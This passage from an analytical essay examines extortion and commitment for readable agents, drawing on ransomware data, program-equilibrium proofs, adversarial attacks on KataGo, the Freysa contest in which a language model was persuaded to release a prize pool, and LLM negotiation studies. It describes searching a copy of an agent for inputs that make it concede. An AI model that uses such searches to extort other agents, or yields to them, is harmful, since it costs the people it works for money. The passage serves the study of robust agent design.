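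Their chat logs give better evidence that insurance cover affects demands. One attacker wrote, "Look, we know about your cyber insurance. Let's save a lot of time together?" and refused to go below the insured amount. Insurers report similar cases. According to Resilience (2026), groups such as Interlock look for policies among stolen files and keep their demands below the coverage limit. Coalition's *How hackers leverage insurance details in ransomware attacks* notes that first demands match victims' limits more often than they used to. Neither insurer says how often this happens, and both sell cyber insurance.

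In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues combined attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with cases from a company that helps victims respond. In the raw figures, 44 per cent of insured victims paid, compared with 24 per cent of uninsured ones. They then analysed 382 attacks with a model that treats the decision to pay separately from the amount. After they controlled for backups, revenue, data theft and other factors, insured victims were no more likely to pay, but when they did, they paid 2.8 times as much.

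This is roughly what we would expect if the attackers knew who was insured. Suppose insurance multiplies every threshold in the uniform model by 2.8. An attacker who can't tell who is insured and asks everyone for 450 would collect from 84 per cent of insured victims and 55 per cent of uninsured ones. An attacker who can tell would ask insured victims for 1,350, and 52 per cent would pay, so insured victims would pay much more than uninsured ones but about as often.

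Other explanations are possible. Victims who are spending an insurer's money may bargain less hard, and companies that depend heavily on their computers may be more likely to buy insurance. The Dutch data do not record whether the attackers had seen a policy. The estimate of insurance's effect on the decision to pay is also imprecise, and is consistent with insurance nearly doubling the odds of payment. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using 481 incidents, found that insured victims received smaller discounts. This again fits attackers who hold out for the insured sum, but does not prove that they know it.

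Recent payment figures suggest that attackers are still far from reading thresholds accurately. *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of ransomware victims insured by Coalition refused to pay in 2025. The average first demand was just over $1 million, and the average payment was $355,000. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) covers 29 negotiation cases that the security company GuidePoint had in the third quarter of 2026. Just under 21 per cent of these clients paid, down from 50 per cent a year earlier, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. That would fit attackers who raise their prices and settle for fewer payers, but only about six clients paid, so the pattern may be due to chance.

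### Changing the threat when the target adapts

Ransomware attackers also switch to a different threat when the old one stops working. A company that can restore its files from backups has little reason to buy a decryption key. In the Dutch data, 11 per cent of victims with fully recoverable backups paid, compared with 27 per cent of those with none. Attackers increasingly steal data and threaten to publish it, which backups cannot prevent. Resilience found that demands based on stolen data alone rose from 49 per cent of extortion claims in the first half of 2025 to 65 per cent in the second. Among the Dutch victims who paid, those who had data stolen paid 4.4 times as much as the others, after the same controls.

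A threat to publish data differs from the model because paying does little to prevent the harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims* cites Resilience's estimate that stolen data eventually leaks in 40 to 50 per cent of cases when the victim refuses, and in 30 to 40 per cent when the victim pays. If paying lowers the chance of a leak by ten percentage points, a victim facing $5 million in damage should pay at most $500,000, even if its insurance would cover far more. Paying for a decryption key is more reliable. Of 119 paying victims in the 2025 study by Meurs and colleagues, only three never received a key, although nine faced further demands after paying.

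### Keeping insurance secret

Insurers who cover kidnappings usually require customers to keep the policy secret, because kidnappers who knew about it could demand a larger ransom. The secrecy also makes its effect hard to measure, since a researcher would have to know which kidnappers had found out about a policy.

Cyber insurance can carry the same obligation, and at least one group has tried to get around it. TechRadar's *This new ransomware strain wants to get your insurance details* describes the HardBit 2.0 ransom note, which asks victims to disclose their cover anonymously so that the attackers can set a demand that the insurer must pay. A victim may be willing to reveal its threshold this way, because it gets its files back and the insurer bears most of the cost. An AI agent that spends its owner's money could face the same temptation.

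Hack and Wu advise companies to keep their insurance policies off any server that attackers could reach, and Resilience gives similar advice. But this secrecy may not help every victim. Insurance Times quotes Roger Franklin, an insurance disputes lawyer, as calling less accurate bargaining by criminals a double-edged sword. In the model, one reason is that attackers who have already broken in and have to guess will sometimes demand too much and carry out the threat. Secrecy helps most if it deters attackers from starting.

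### From companies to programs

The evidence from ransomware probably understates what a threatener could gain by reading a program. An insurance limit shows how much money is available, whereas a payment limit in a program's code can be the most the victim is willing to pay. The threatener can also read public code before spending anything on an attack, and if a thousand companies use the same purchasing agent with the same limit, the threatener only has to analyse it once. A company can move its insurance policy offline, but a program needs its limit to run, so its designers would have to find a way to hide that number while showing whatever else they want others to verify.

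In other respects, programs may be harder to extort. A company's managers make the decision under pressure, often for the first time, while a program can follow a rule its designers chose calmly in advance, such as refusing all threats.

Programs without an explicit limit, such as language models, still have thresholds that others can estimate. Someone with a copy can test it on one demand after another, and the copy need not keep a record of earlier tests. If the threshold is stable and lies between 0 and 1,000, ten tests that each halve the remaining range are enough to locate it to within about one unit. A language model's answer may also vary with the wording of the threat or between runs. The threatener then has a range of possible thresholds for each wording, and can look for the wording with the highest thresholds.

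## Finding the inputs on which a readable agent concedes

A threatener who rewords a threat until the target gives in is searching over inputs. Let π be the target's policy, which turns an input x into an output π(x). The input may be a message, a price, a board position or another program's source code. The searcher gains v(π(x)) from the output and spends c(x) producing the input, so it looks for the x that maximizes v(π(x)) − c(x). Fitting a demand to a threshold is a simple case, in which the inputs are amounts of money and the policy changes its answer only once.

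Someone with a copy of an agent can search for its worst behaviour, which ordinary counterparties would rarely see. Suppose an agent pays an unjustified demand for $5,000 on only one input in 10,000. Someone who sends it a random input gains 50 cents on average. Someone who can test inputs on a copy at one cent each will spend $100 on average to find one that works, and can then use it to collect the $5,000.

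### Three kinds of access

A searcher who can only question the live agent gets few attempts, because the agent may charge for each one, keep a record or break off contact. Twenty random attempts on the agent above would succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time. But a searcher can learn from how the agent refuses. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists clues to an agent's private limit, including how quickly it replies, how the size of its concessions changes, and how many rounds pass before its offers settle. The paper considers only an observer who watches a negotiation. An opponent who chose offers to draw out the limit would probably learn more.

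Someone with a copy of the agent can run it on any number of inputs and automate the search for those on which it concedes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes methods that train an opponent to play a best response to a particular agent, and another method that searches for situations the agent handles badly without training an opponent.

A searcher who has the agent's full code can work backwards from the output, which is easy when the code states a payment limit. If the agent is a neural network, the searcher can use its weights to calculate which changes to an input push the output towards a concession. This usually takes far fewer attempts than trying inputs blindly.

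Even an agent's full code does not always reveal the input that makes it concede. Suppose a program pays anyone who enters the right 256-bit password, chosen at random, and stores only a cryptographic hash of that password, a scrambled version that nobody knows how to reverse. A reader can see that the right password will make the program pay, but would have to try up to about 10⁷⁷ passwords to find it.

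### CUPOD's proof limit

CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, takes the opponent's source code as input. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will defect against it, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploiter wants a program that defects while CUPOD cooperates, because that outcome gives the exploiter 5 and CUPOD 0.

Critch and colleagues work through two limits. If k is 10, DefectBot is enough. It plainly defects against everyone, but no proof of this fits into ten characters, so CUPOD finds nothing and cooperates. If k is a billion, CUPOD has room for a proof of about 200,000 pages, far more than it needs for a program this simple. It finds the proof and defects, and each player gets 1. (This is a mathematical result, since no computer could try every string of that length.)

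To exploit the second version, someone needs a program that defects but has no proof of defection shorter than a billion characters. The program could first run a very long calculation whose result its author already knows, and defect because of that result. A proof of defection may then have to retrace the calculation. The author can work out from the published limit how long the calculation has to be. Keeping the limit secret would help only a little, because the author could make the calculation long enough for a limit well above any plausible value.

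A CUPOD with a very low limit loses to DefectBot, but a very high limit lowers its payoff against its own copy. Critch and colleagues prove that two copies of CUPOD with a large enough k defect against each other, so each gets 1 instead of 3. The reasoning is the same as for DUPOC, with the actions swapped.

DUPOC avoids exploitation because it defects when its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so an opponent gains nothing by being hard to analyse. Designers of payment software can similarly write a program that pays unless it finds evidence of fraud, or one that withholds payment until it has established that the money is due. Someone who has read the first program can get a false claim paid by making it too complicated for the fraud check.

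### Rice's theorem

No general test can read any program and always report correctly whether it ever concedes. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. The theorem applies to any property that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

No algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether it never concedes. For any program M, we can build an agent that responds to every demand by running M and concedes once M finishes. If M runs forever, the agent never answers and so never concedes. A test for "never concedes" would therefore also determine whether M ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

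It also follows that no limit k makes CUPOD safe from every defector. If every program that defects against CUPOD could be proved to do so in at most k characters, checking all strings up to that length would decide whether any given program defects against it, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

The theorem hinders an attacker much less, because the attacker needs only one input that works. An attacker with a copy of the agent can run it on the first input for one second, then on the first two inputs for two seconds each, then on the first three for three seconds each, and so on. If the agent concedes on any input, this search eventually finds one, though it can take longer than the age of the universe, as with the password. If the agent never concedes, the search runs forever and the attacker never learns from it that no such input exists.

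### Programs that a designer can verify

Rice's theorem rules out a test that decides, for every program, whether it ever concedes, but a designer can still prove that a particular program never does. The proof that no opponent exploits DUPOC is an example.

The easiest programs to verify have few possible inputs and always finish within a fixed time. If a purchasing program accepts only whole-dollar prices up to $1 million, its designer can run it on every price. This is impossible for a program that reads free text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different messages of 1,000 words.

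A program's structure can make testing unnecessary. If the line of code that decides receives only the price and compares it with $500, the wording of the seller's message cannot change the decision. Barasz and colleagues study modal agents, another restricted class, which decide only from what they can prove about each other. A finite calculation gives the outcome between any two of them. But these agents have unlimited time to search for proofs, and Critch and colleagues consider it unclear whether the results carry over to all the corresponding agents with limited time.

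Nobody can verify a large language model in these ways, but a designer can have a small, easily verified program check the model's decisions before any money is committed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that would lose them money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.0 to 0.6 per cent for the stronger groups. Liang and Xu conclude that the weaker models need an automatic check on the profit from each contract.

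The stronger models' low rates of bad contracts were measured against opponents who were not looking for weaknesses. At a rate of 0.6 per cent, a seller who could practise on a copy of the model would get a bad contract about once in every 170 attempts, and could then study what led to it. A profit check would block that contract, but the seller could still work out the least profitable contract that passes the check and offer it.

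### Adversarial opponents in Go

The most thoroughly measured input searches come from the board game Go, in which two players compete for territory by placing stones. Threats play no part because one player's win is the other's loss, but here too an attacker with a copy of a fixed policy searches for play that defeats it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its neural network on any position but did not use its weights. They trained an opponent, which started with random play, against frozen copies of KataGo.

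Their first opponent, trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this, the opponent lost all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the training against the patched program and found a different weakness, involving large groups of stones that form a ring.

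This second opponent was trained with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against the original program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet amateurs can beat this opponent. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group.

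An attacker can also search a readable program for weaknesses and use what it finds against a program it cannot read. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. The strategy was far more successful when a person played it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won over 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

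KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The old opponent then won none of 50 games against a newer version that examined 32 positions per move. After more training, the opponent won 47 per cent of its games against the same version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: the developers' extra training, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a neural network with a different design. The table shows how often attackers won. The figures can't be used to rank the defences because they involve different amounts of look-ahead.

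| Defence | Attacks known beforehand | Attack fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on chosen positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 90% |
| Different network design | 2.5% | 78% |

Fitting the attack to the first defence took 8 per cent of the computation that the defence had used. Fitting it to the second took 26 per cent of all the computation used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack on the second program that took under 5 per cent. This attack won 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096, so the nine rounds had made the program harder to beat when it had time to look ahead.

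Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. But a published program stays the same while attackers keep searching. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while opponents are trying to learn its weaknesses. This would make the search harder, but it would also make the program less predictable to those who want to cooperate with it.

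### Freysa and the trading bots

Freysa was a language model that controlled a pool of money and had instructions not to release it. In November 2024, its developers offered the pool to anyone who could persuade it to transfer the money. Willison reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect the source code and the instructions. Participants paid a fee for each message, which rose during the game and reached $444.36 by the end. After 195 participants had sent 482 messages, one participant won about $45,000.

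Freysa rejected nearly every message and still lost the whole pool. At the final fee, a message was worth sending if it had about a 1 per cent chance of success. To the extent that participants had access to the same language model, they could improve their chances by testing messages on a copy of the public program and paying to send only those they thought would work. The game does not show how much the public code helped, because no one ran the same contest with the code hidden. Still, several hundred failed attempts are poor evidence that an agent is safe when the prize is large enough to keep people trying.

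Trading programs on public blockchains face similar searches. Whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides the sequence in which traders' orders take effect. According to Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, block producers can simulate the pending orders as often as they like to find the most profitable trade of their own to insert just before or after someone else's. The other trader then gets a worse price.

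Bots that look for such trades can become targets themselves, because their past trades are public and reveal the rules they follow. Suppose a bot spends $10,000 whenever it sees a pending order that should let it resell at a $300 profit. Someone who has worked out this rule can place an order that looks like such an opportunity and arrange for the resale to fail. If the bot loses its whole stake, that wipes out the profit from about 33 successful trades.

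Penalties may not deter this kind of search. Most blockchain systems rely on detecting violations of a commitment and punishing them afterwards, which Sun and colleagues consider inadequate when a few violations can pay enormously. They cite a $20 million loss caused by someone exploiting unequal payoffs in commitments. A $1 million deposit that participants forfeit for breaking a rule deters violations that pay less than that, so a searcher looks for one that pays more.

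### Language models as negotiators

When the agent is a language model, someone searching for inputs on which it concedes can also vary the wording of their messages. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a model as a buyer against three kinds of seller: one that begged, one that insulted and threatened the buyer, and one that refused to compromise. The untrained buyer's average reward was negative against all three. After training that rewarded it for good deals, it scored 0.70 against begging sellers, 0.50 against insulting ones and 0.12 against unyielding ones. A seller who knew which buyer it faced could therefore choose the tone that worked best.

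So far, ordinary language models have been poor at exploiting such knowledge. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models bargain over groceries, each playing both buyer and seller. In all five, when only one side knew the other's price limit, that side got the smaller share of the gains from trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the seller got 48 per cent when both sides knew each other's limits and 29 per cent when only the seller knew the buyer's. The informed side tended to concede towards the uninformed side's ambitious first offers.

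*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale. Telling the seller what the buyer cared about raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the seller clearly did not profit. The models usually identified the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but then conceded on those points without asking for enough in return.

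This weakness matters when researchers test for exploitation. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain on a person's behalf, uses a rule-based opponent. The paper describes this opponent as harsher than current language models, citing findings by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. Testing against an ordinary language model could make an agent that reveals its limit look safer than it is.

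Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model as a seller in repeated bargaining against a fixed copy of the untrained model, much as the Go attackers had trained against frozen copies of KataGo. The seller knew the buyer's limit and was rewarded for profit. The average price rose by 35 per cent of the total gains from trade with one training method and by 47 per cent with the other. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by agreeing.

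The models trained for profit also made more misleading claims about their own limits. In an example from a related run, in which one model learned to play both roles, the messages stayed as bland as before and only the offers changed. A filter for threatening or manipulative language would probably have missed this, but a program that compared each price with the buyer's limit would have blocked the losing deals.

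## Committing first against a predictable response

Someone who knows how an agent responds doesn't always have to search for an unusual input. It can be enough to act first, in a way that nobody can undo, and leave the agent to make the best of it. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight (Row's payoff comes first):

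| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma defecting is always best, but here the best action depends on what the other driver does. If Row thinks Column will go straight with probability s, Row's expected payoff is 3 − s from swerving and 4 − 4s from going straight, so Row should swerve if s is greater than one third. The game has two pure Nash equilibria, in which exactly one driver swerves. In a third equilibrium both drivers randomise, going straight a third of the time, and each has an expected payoff of about 2.67.

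In *Strategic moves and commitment*, from Collins's online textbook, one driver in a game of chicken rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window, so that driver can only go straight. The other driver gets 2 by swerving and 0 by not swerving. An agent that always plays its best response therefore swerves and gets 2, which is also its minimax payoff, while the driver without a steering wheel gets 4. A one-line program that always goes straight would get the same result against a sophisticated program that reads its opponent and best-responds.

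Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader and the one who responds the follower. The leader's success depends on four premises:

1. The leader can bind itself.
2. The follower sees that the leader has done so.
3. The follower best-responds, and the leader knows it.
4. The leader moves in time, before the follower has committed to anything.

### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller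 would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, the buyer gets the house at that price.

A driver who only announces that she will go straight has not changed her incentives. If the follower stays on course, she still does better by swerving, which gets her 2, than by crashing. Suppose the follower thinks there is a probability b that she can't turn, and that she will otherwise swerve if he stays on course. Swerving gets him 2 and staying on course gets him 4(1 − b), so he swerves only if b is above one half.

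Schelling points out that the bet on the house is weaker than it looks. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Betting with many people would make it more expensive to buy them all out. A software agent's commitment has a similar loophole if its developer can still change the code. Reading the code shows how the current version will act, but someone may replace that version before the cars meet.

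### Imperfect observation

A leader who binds itself without the follower's knowledge has given up its freedom for nothing. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, made a much stronger claim, that even a slight error in what the follower observes removes the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested it with a game modelled on his. The leader picks the row and the follower picks the column, and the payoffs are in German marks:

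| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Bottom** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both players choose at once, Bottom gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects Bottom and plays Right, and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader visibly commits to Top first, the follower's best reply is Left, and the leader gets 4.80.

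Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader plays Top, the follower should treat a report of "Bottom" as a mistake and play Left anyway. But then the leader can switch to Bottom and collect 6.40. So a sure choice of Top can't be part of an equilibrium, however rare the errors. The only pure equilibrium left is Bottom and Right, the same as if the follower had seen nothing.

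Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. One such equilibrium stays close to the leader's favourite outcome when errors are rare. With a one per cent error, the leader plays Top 99 per cent of the time. A report of "Bottom" is then equally likely to be right or wrong, and the follower who receives it plays Left about half the time. This response is just enough to stop the leader from playing Bottom more often. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.78, and about 4.60 even if one report in ten is wrong, so the commitment keeps most of its value.

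The experiment supported van Damme and Hurkens. Students at Humboldt University in Berlin played the game for five rounds, with a new opponent each time. With a one per cent error, the number of leaders choosing Top rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With ten per cent it rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session 9 of 11 leaders chose Top by the end. In all the games with errors, followers who received a report of "Top" played Right in only 16 of 212 cases. They trusted the report, and the leaders learned to expect this. The groups were small and the game was simple, but leaders would learn the same thing about a program that best-responds to the most likely reading of its opponent.

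In Chicken, errors do less damage to the leader's position, because the outcome in which the leader goes straight and the follower swerves is already a Nash equilibrium when both choose at once, so it survives them. The opposite outcome also survives, in which the follower goes straight whatever the report and the leader expects this and swerves. It would not survive if the follower could see the leader's move without error, because a follower who saw the leader go straight would do better to swerve. Errors therefore give the follower a possible reason to ignore the commitment, but they don't guarantee that it will. A follower who simply acts on its beliefs will swerve if it is a little over one third sure that the leader will go straight, and a fairly poor report can be enough for that.

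The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games even a small cost of observation makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the leader's action were invisible. This is because a follower who already expects a certain action has no reason to pay to check it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to stick to it. The result assumes full rationality, and commitment regains its value when players are prone to error. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether commitment keeps its value when agents are costly to read. In Chicken, refusing to look protects a follower only if the leader knows about the refusal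 before committing.

### Stubborn followers and late leaders

Committing is risky for the leader if the follower might not swerve. Suppose the follower swerves with probability y, and both would swerve if the leader made no commitment. The leader's expected payoff is 4y from committing and 3 from not committing, so committing is worthwhile only if y is above three quarters. An agent can therefore discourage leaders from committing without refusing to swerve every time.

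Schelling lists ways for a potential victim to become a bad target, such as being unable to understand a threat, too obstinate to heed it, or out of reach of messages. The victim has to establish this reputation before the other side commits. After that, he remarks, it does no good to be incredulous or out of town when the messenger arrives. The follower can also commit in advance, as the leader does. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock system. Time locks on bank vaults serve the same purpose, since a robber gains little by threatening a clerk who can't open the vault.

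Timing matters because if both drivers in Chicken commit to going straight, they crash. Schelling imagines people who bargain by post, with each offer binding once signed. Either may sign before the other's letter arrives, which can leave both bound to incompatible terms. A person who can't receive letters has an advantage if the other knows it, since nothing the other writes can stop him from signing. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) describes a trade-off between committing early, which forces the opponent to best-respond, and waiting in order to best-respond oneself. In Chicken, if both drivers swerve when neither commits, a driver does better to wait once the chance that the other has already committed exceeds one third, but both may judge that chance to be low and commit.

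Publishing a decision procedure is itself a move in this sequence. An agent that publishes a rule of best-responding tells every later opponent that if they commit first, it will adapt to their commitment.

### The predictor's disadvantage

By the same reasoning, a perfect predictor can lose to an opponent who predicts nothing. If one driver always foresees what the other will do and chooses the best response, the other only has to decide to go straight. The predictor will foresee this and swerve.

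The political scientist Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, studied this problem for an omniscient being playing against an ordinary person. There are 78 distinct two-player, two-action games in which both players rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of these games, including Chicken, the ordinary player can get its best outcome, and the omniscient player an inferior one, because the ordinary player knows that the other is omniscient. In two more games the omniscient player also does worse than its opponent, though the opponent gets only its second-best outcome.

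The loss depends on the opponent knowing about the predictor's ability. Suppose the opponent randomises as in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, going straight one third of the time, while the predictor secretly foresees each result. The predictor goes straight whenever the opponent is about to swerve, and swerves otherwise. It earns 4 two thirds of the time and 2 the rest, or about 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 without foresight. If the opponent finds out, it goes straight every time, and the predictor's payoff falls to 2.

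Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of an advanced AI system that predicts people very well but is opaque to them. People can then make commitments that the system is sure to notice, but it can't make commitments that they are sure to notice. The system could decide never to yield, but that won't deter people who can't see the decision. In Chicken, an agent therefore gains if others can read its commitment to go straight, and loses if they can read its willingness to swerve.

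Brams proposes a solution in which the players can keep moving after their first choices. Suppose both drivers start by swerving. If Row switches to going straight, Column can go straight too, and then Row's best move is to swerve, which leaves Column with 4 and Row with 2. A far-sighted Row therefore stays at 3. This solution suits a standoff between two countries that can mobilise and stand down again, but drivers who have collided can't make another move. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. That seems right for games in which each player chooses once and for all, as long as the predictor keeps best-responding. The predictor could refuse to, but it would have to show this before the other player commits.

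### Refusing to reward a commitment

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the best effects. If the other driver has already thrown out the steering wheel, it recommends swerving, because the agent can't undo that. Two rival theories disagree in some cases. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, tells the agent to follow the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, tells the agent to choose the best output for its decision procedure, given that anyone who predicts the agent is in effect running the same procedure.

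Both theories recommend refusing blackmail when the blackmailer wrote only because he predicted that the agent would pay. Baumann says an agent should refuse if refusing makes it sufficiently more likely that nobody would have threatened it.

In Chicken, whether a follower should yield to a leader who commits first depends on how accurately the leader predicts its response. Suppose the leader predicts with accuracy a whether the follower will yield, and commits only if it expects yielding. Otherwise both swerve. A follower whose policy is to yield gets 2 when the leader predicts correctly and 3 when it doesn't, which averages 3 − a. A follower whose policy is to go straight even if the leader commits gets 3 when predicted correctly and 0 otherwise, which averages 3a. Refusing to yield is therefore the better policy if a exceeds 75 per cent. This makes it suitable for agents that others can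 read, since an opaque agent that refused would keep facing leaders who wrongly expected it to yield.

One objection to refusing is that some leaders go straight whatever they predict, perhaps because their steering has jammed. If one opponent in three is like this and the rest predict perfectly, yielding and refusing both average 2. If more than one in three are like this, yielding is better. The follower could instead refuse only if the leader committed because it expected yielding, and swerve if the leader's steering has jammed. But a designer who has heard that most followers yield can write a program that always goes straight without looking at the particular follower. To classify that program, the follower would have to know whether the designer would have written it in a world where nobody yields. This is Elhauge's test for contrived threats, and it is just as hard to apply here.

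A deeper objection is that the theories don't determine who gets to set the terms. The follower reasons that refusing will deter the leader, but the leader can reason that ignoring refusals will make the follower stop refusing. Baumann considers agents that can simulate each other perfectly and finds both arguments plausible at first sight. He sees no obvious solution and finds it unclear whether better prediction on both sides favours threateners or their targets. If both agents refuse to give way, they will crash, whichever decision theory they follow.

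An agent's policy of refusing also depends on what it believed when it chose that policy. An agent that expected few stubborn drivers may find that half are stubborn. If it keeps refusing, it averages 1.5, when yielding would bring 2. It could revise its policy as it learns, but then leaders have a reason to supply evidence that makes yielding look sensible. An agent that never revises its policy can't be manipulated this way, but it also can't correct its designer's mistakes, so how much it should be willing to learn depends on which danger is greater.

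The dispute matters less to a designer than to an agent already facing a commitment. A designer chooses the program before any leader reads it, so the choice causally affects what leaders do. Causal decision theory can therefore recommend a program that refuses, just as it would recommend the time lock on the vault. The theories disagree about what an agent should do when nobody equipped it in advance and it already sees the other car coming.

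Baumann notes that a pure causal decision theorist might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, so its targets could ignore the threat. An agent that regards its own choice as linked to those of similar agents has a different reason not to extort others, because doing so makes it more likely that others will extort it. If such agents are equally likely to be the leader, who commits first, or the follower in Chicken, and leaders always commit, each averages (4 + 2)/2 = 3. That is no more than they would get if everyone swerved, and a single crash would lower the average.

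### Commitments that help the follower

Moving first is not always bullying, because it can leave the other player better off too. Suppose two programs must use the same message format, and Row prefers format A while Column prefers format B. If they match, the program whose favourite they use gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they don't match, both get 0. When they choose simultaneously and play the mixed equilibrium, each expects only 1.2. But if Row visibly commits to A, Column does best by also choosing A, so Row gets 3 and Column gets 2, which is more than either expected without a leader.

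Even in Chicken, a commitment can help the follower if the alternative is bad enough. If each driver independently goes straight with probability s, each expects 3(1 − s²), which falls below 2, the payoff for swerving while the other goes straight, once s is above about 58 per cent. Above that point, a driver gains when the other visibly commits to going straight, even though the first driver then has to swerve.

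A leader can also bind itself to a conditional rule. Collins separates unconditional commitments from threats and promises, which depend on what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader might promise to cooperate if the follower cooperates first, and otherwise to defect. The follower then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Without a binding promise, the follower would expect the leader to defect and get 5, so both would defect and get 1 instead of 3.

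Schelling observes that someone who threatens to fight if attacked may only be communicating incentives that already exist, and that both parties gain if this prevents the attack. He also notes that leading isn't always an advantage. In price leadership, where one firm sets a price and its competitors follow, small firms may avoid the role and the largest has to take it on. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader that can commit to probabilities as well as to single actions does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game without a leader. The follower may do better or worse than in that game.

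A follower can test a commitment as it would a threat, by asking how it would have fared if the leader had been unable to commit. In the format game, Column would have expected 1.2, so it has good reason to let Row lead, and a program that ignored every commitment would sometimes choose B and get nothing. In Chicken between two careful drivers, the leader's commitment lowers the follower's payoff from 3 to 2. The same best-response rule produces both results, so a designer who wants to keep the first and avoid the second has to make the program's response depend on whether the commitment leaves the program better or worse off.

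## Commitments that depend on other commitments

A program that accepts helpful commitments and resists harmful ones is itself a commitment, and other players can design their own rules in response to it. Suppose Alice can publish a program that will press her button unless Bob pays. If Bob has made no commitment when she publishes it, he loses least by paying. If he has already published a program that never pays anyone whose program threatens him, she has no reason to publish hers.

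A commitment can also punish the other side for making a commitment of its own. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) adapts an example from nuclear deterrence. British prime ministers write secret letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters call for retaliation. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and bring on the attack, or forbid it and leave the country without a deterrent. A prime minister who moved first could instead announce that Britain would attack unless the enemy's orders ruled out retaliation.

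### Commitment races

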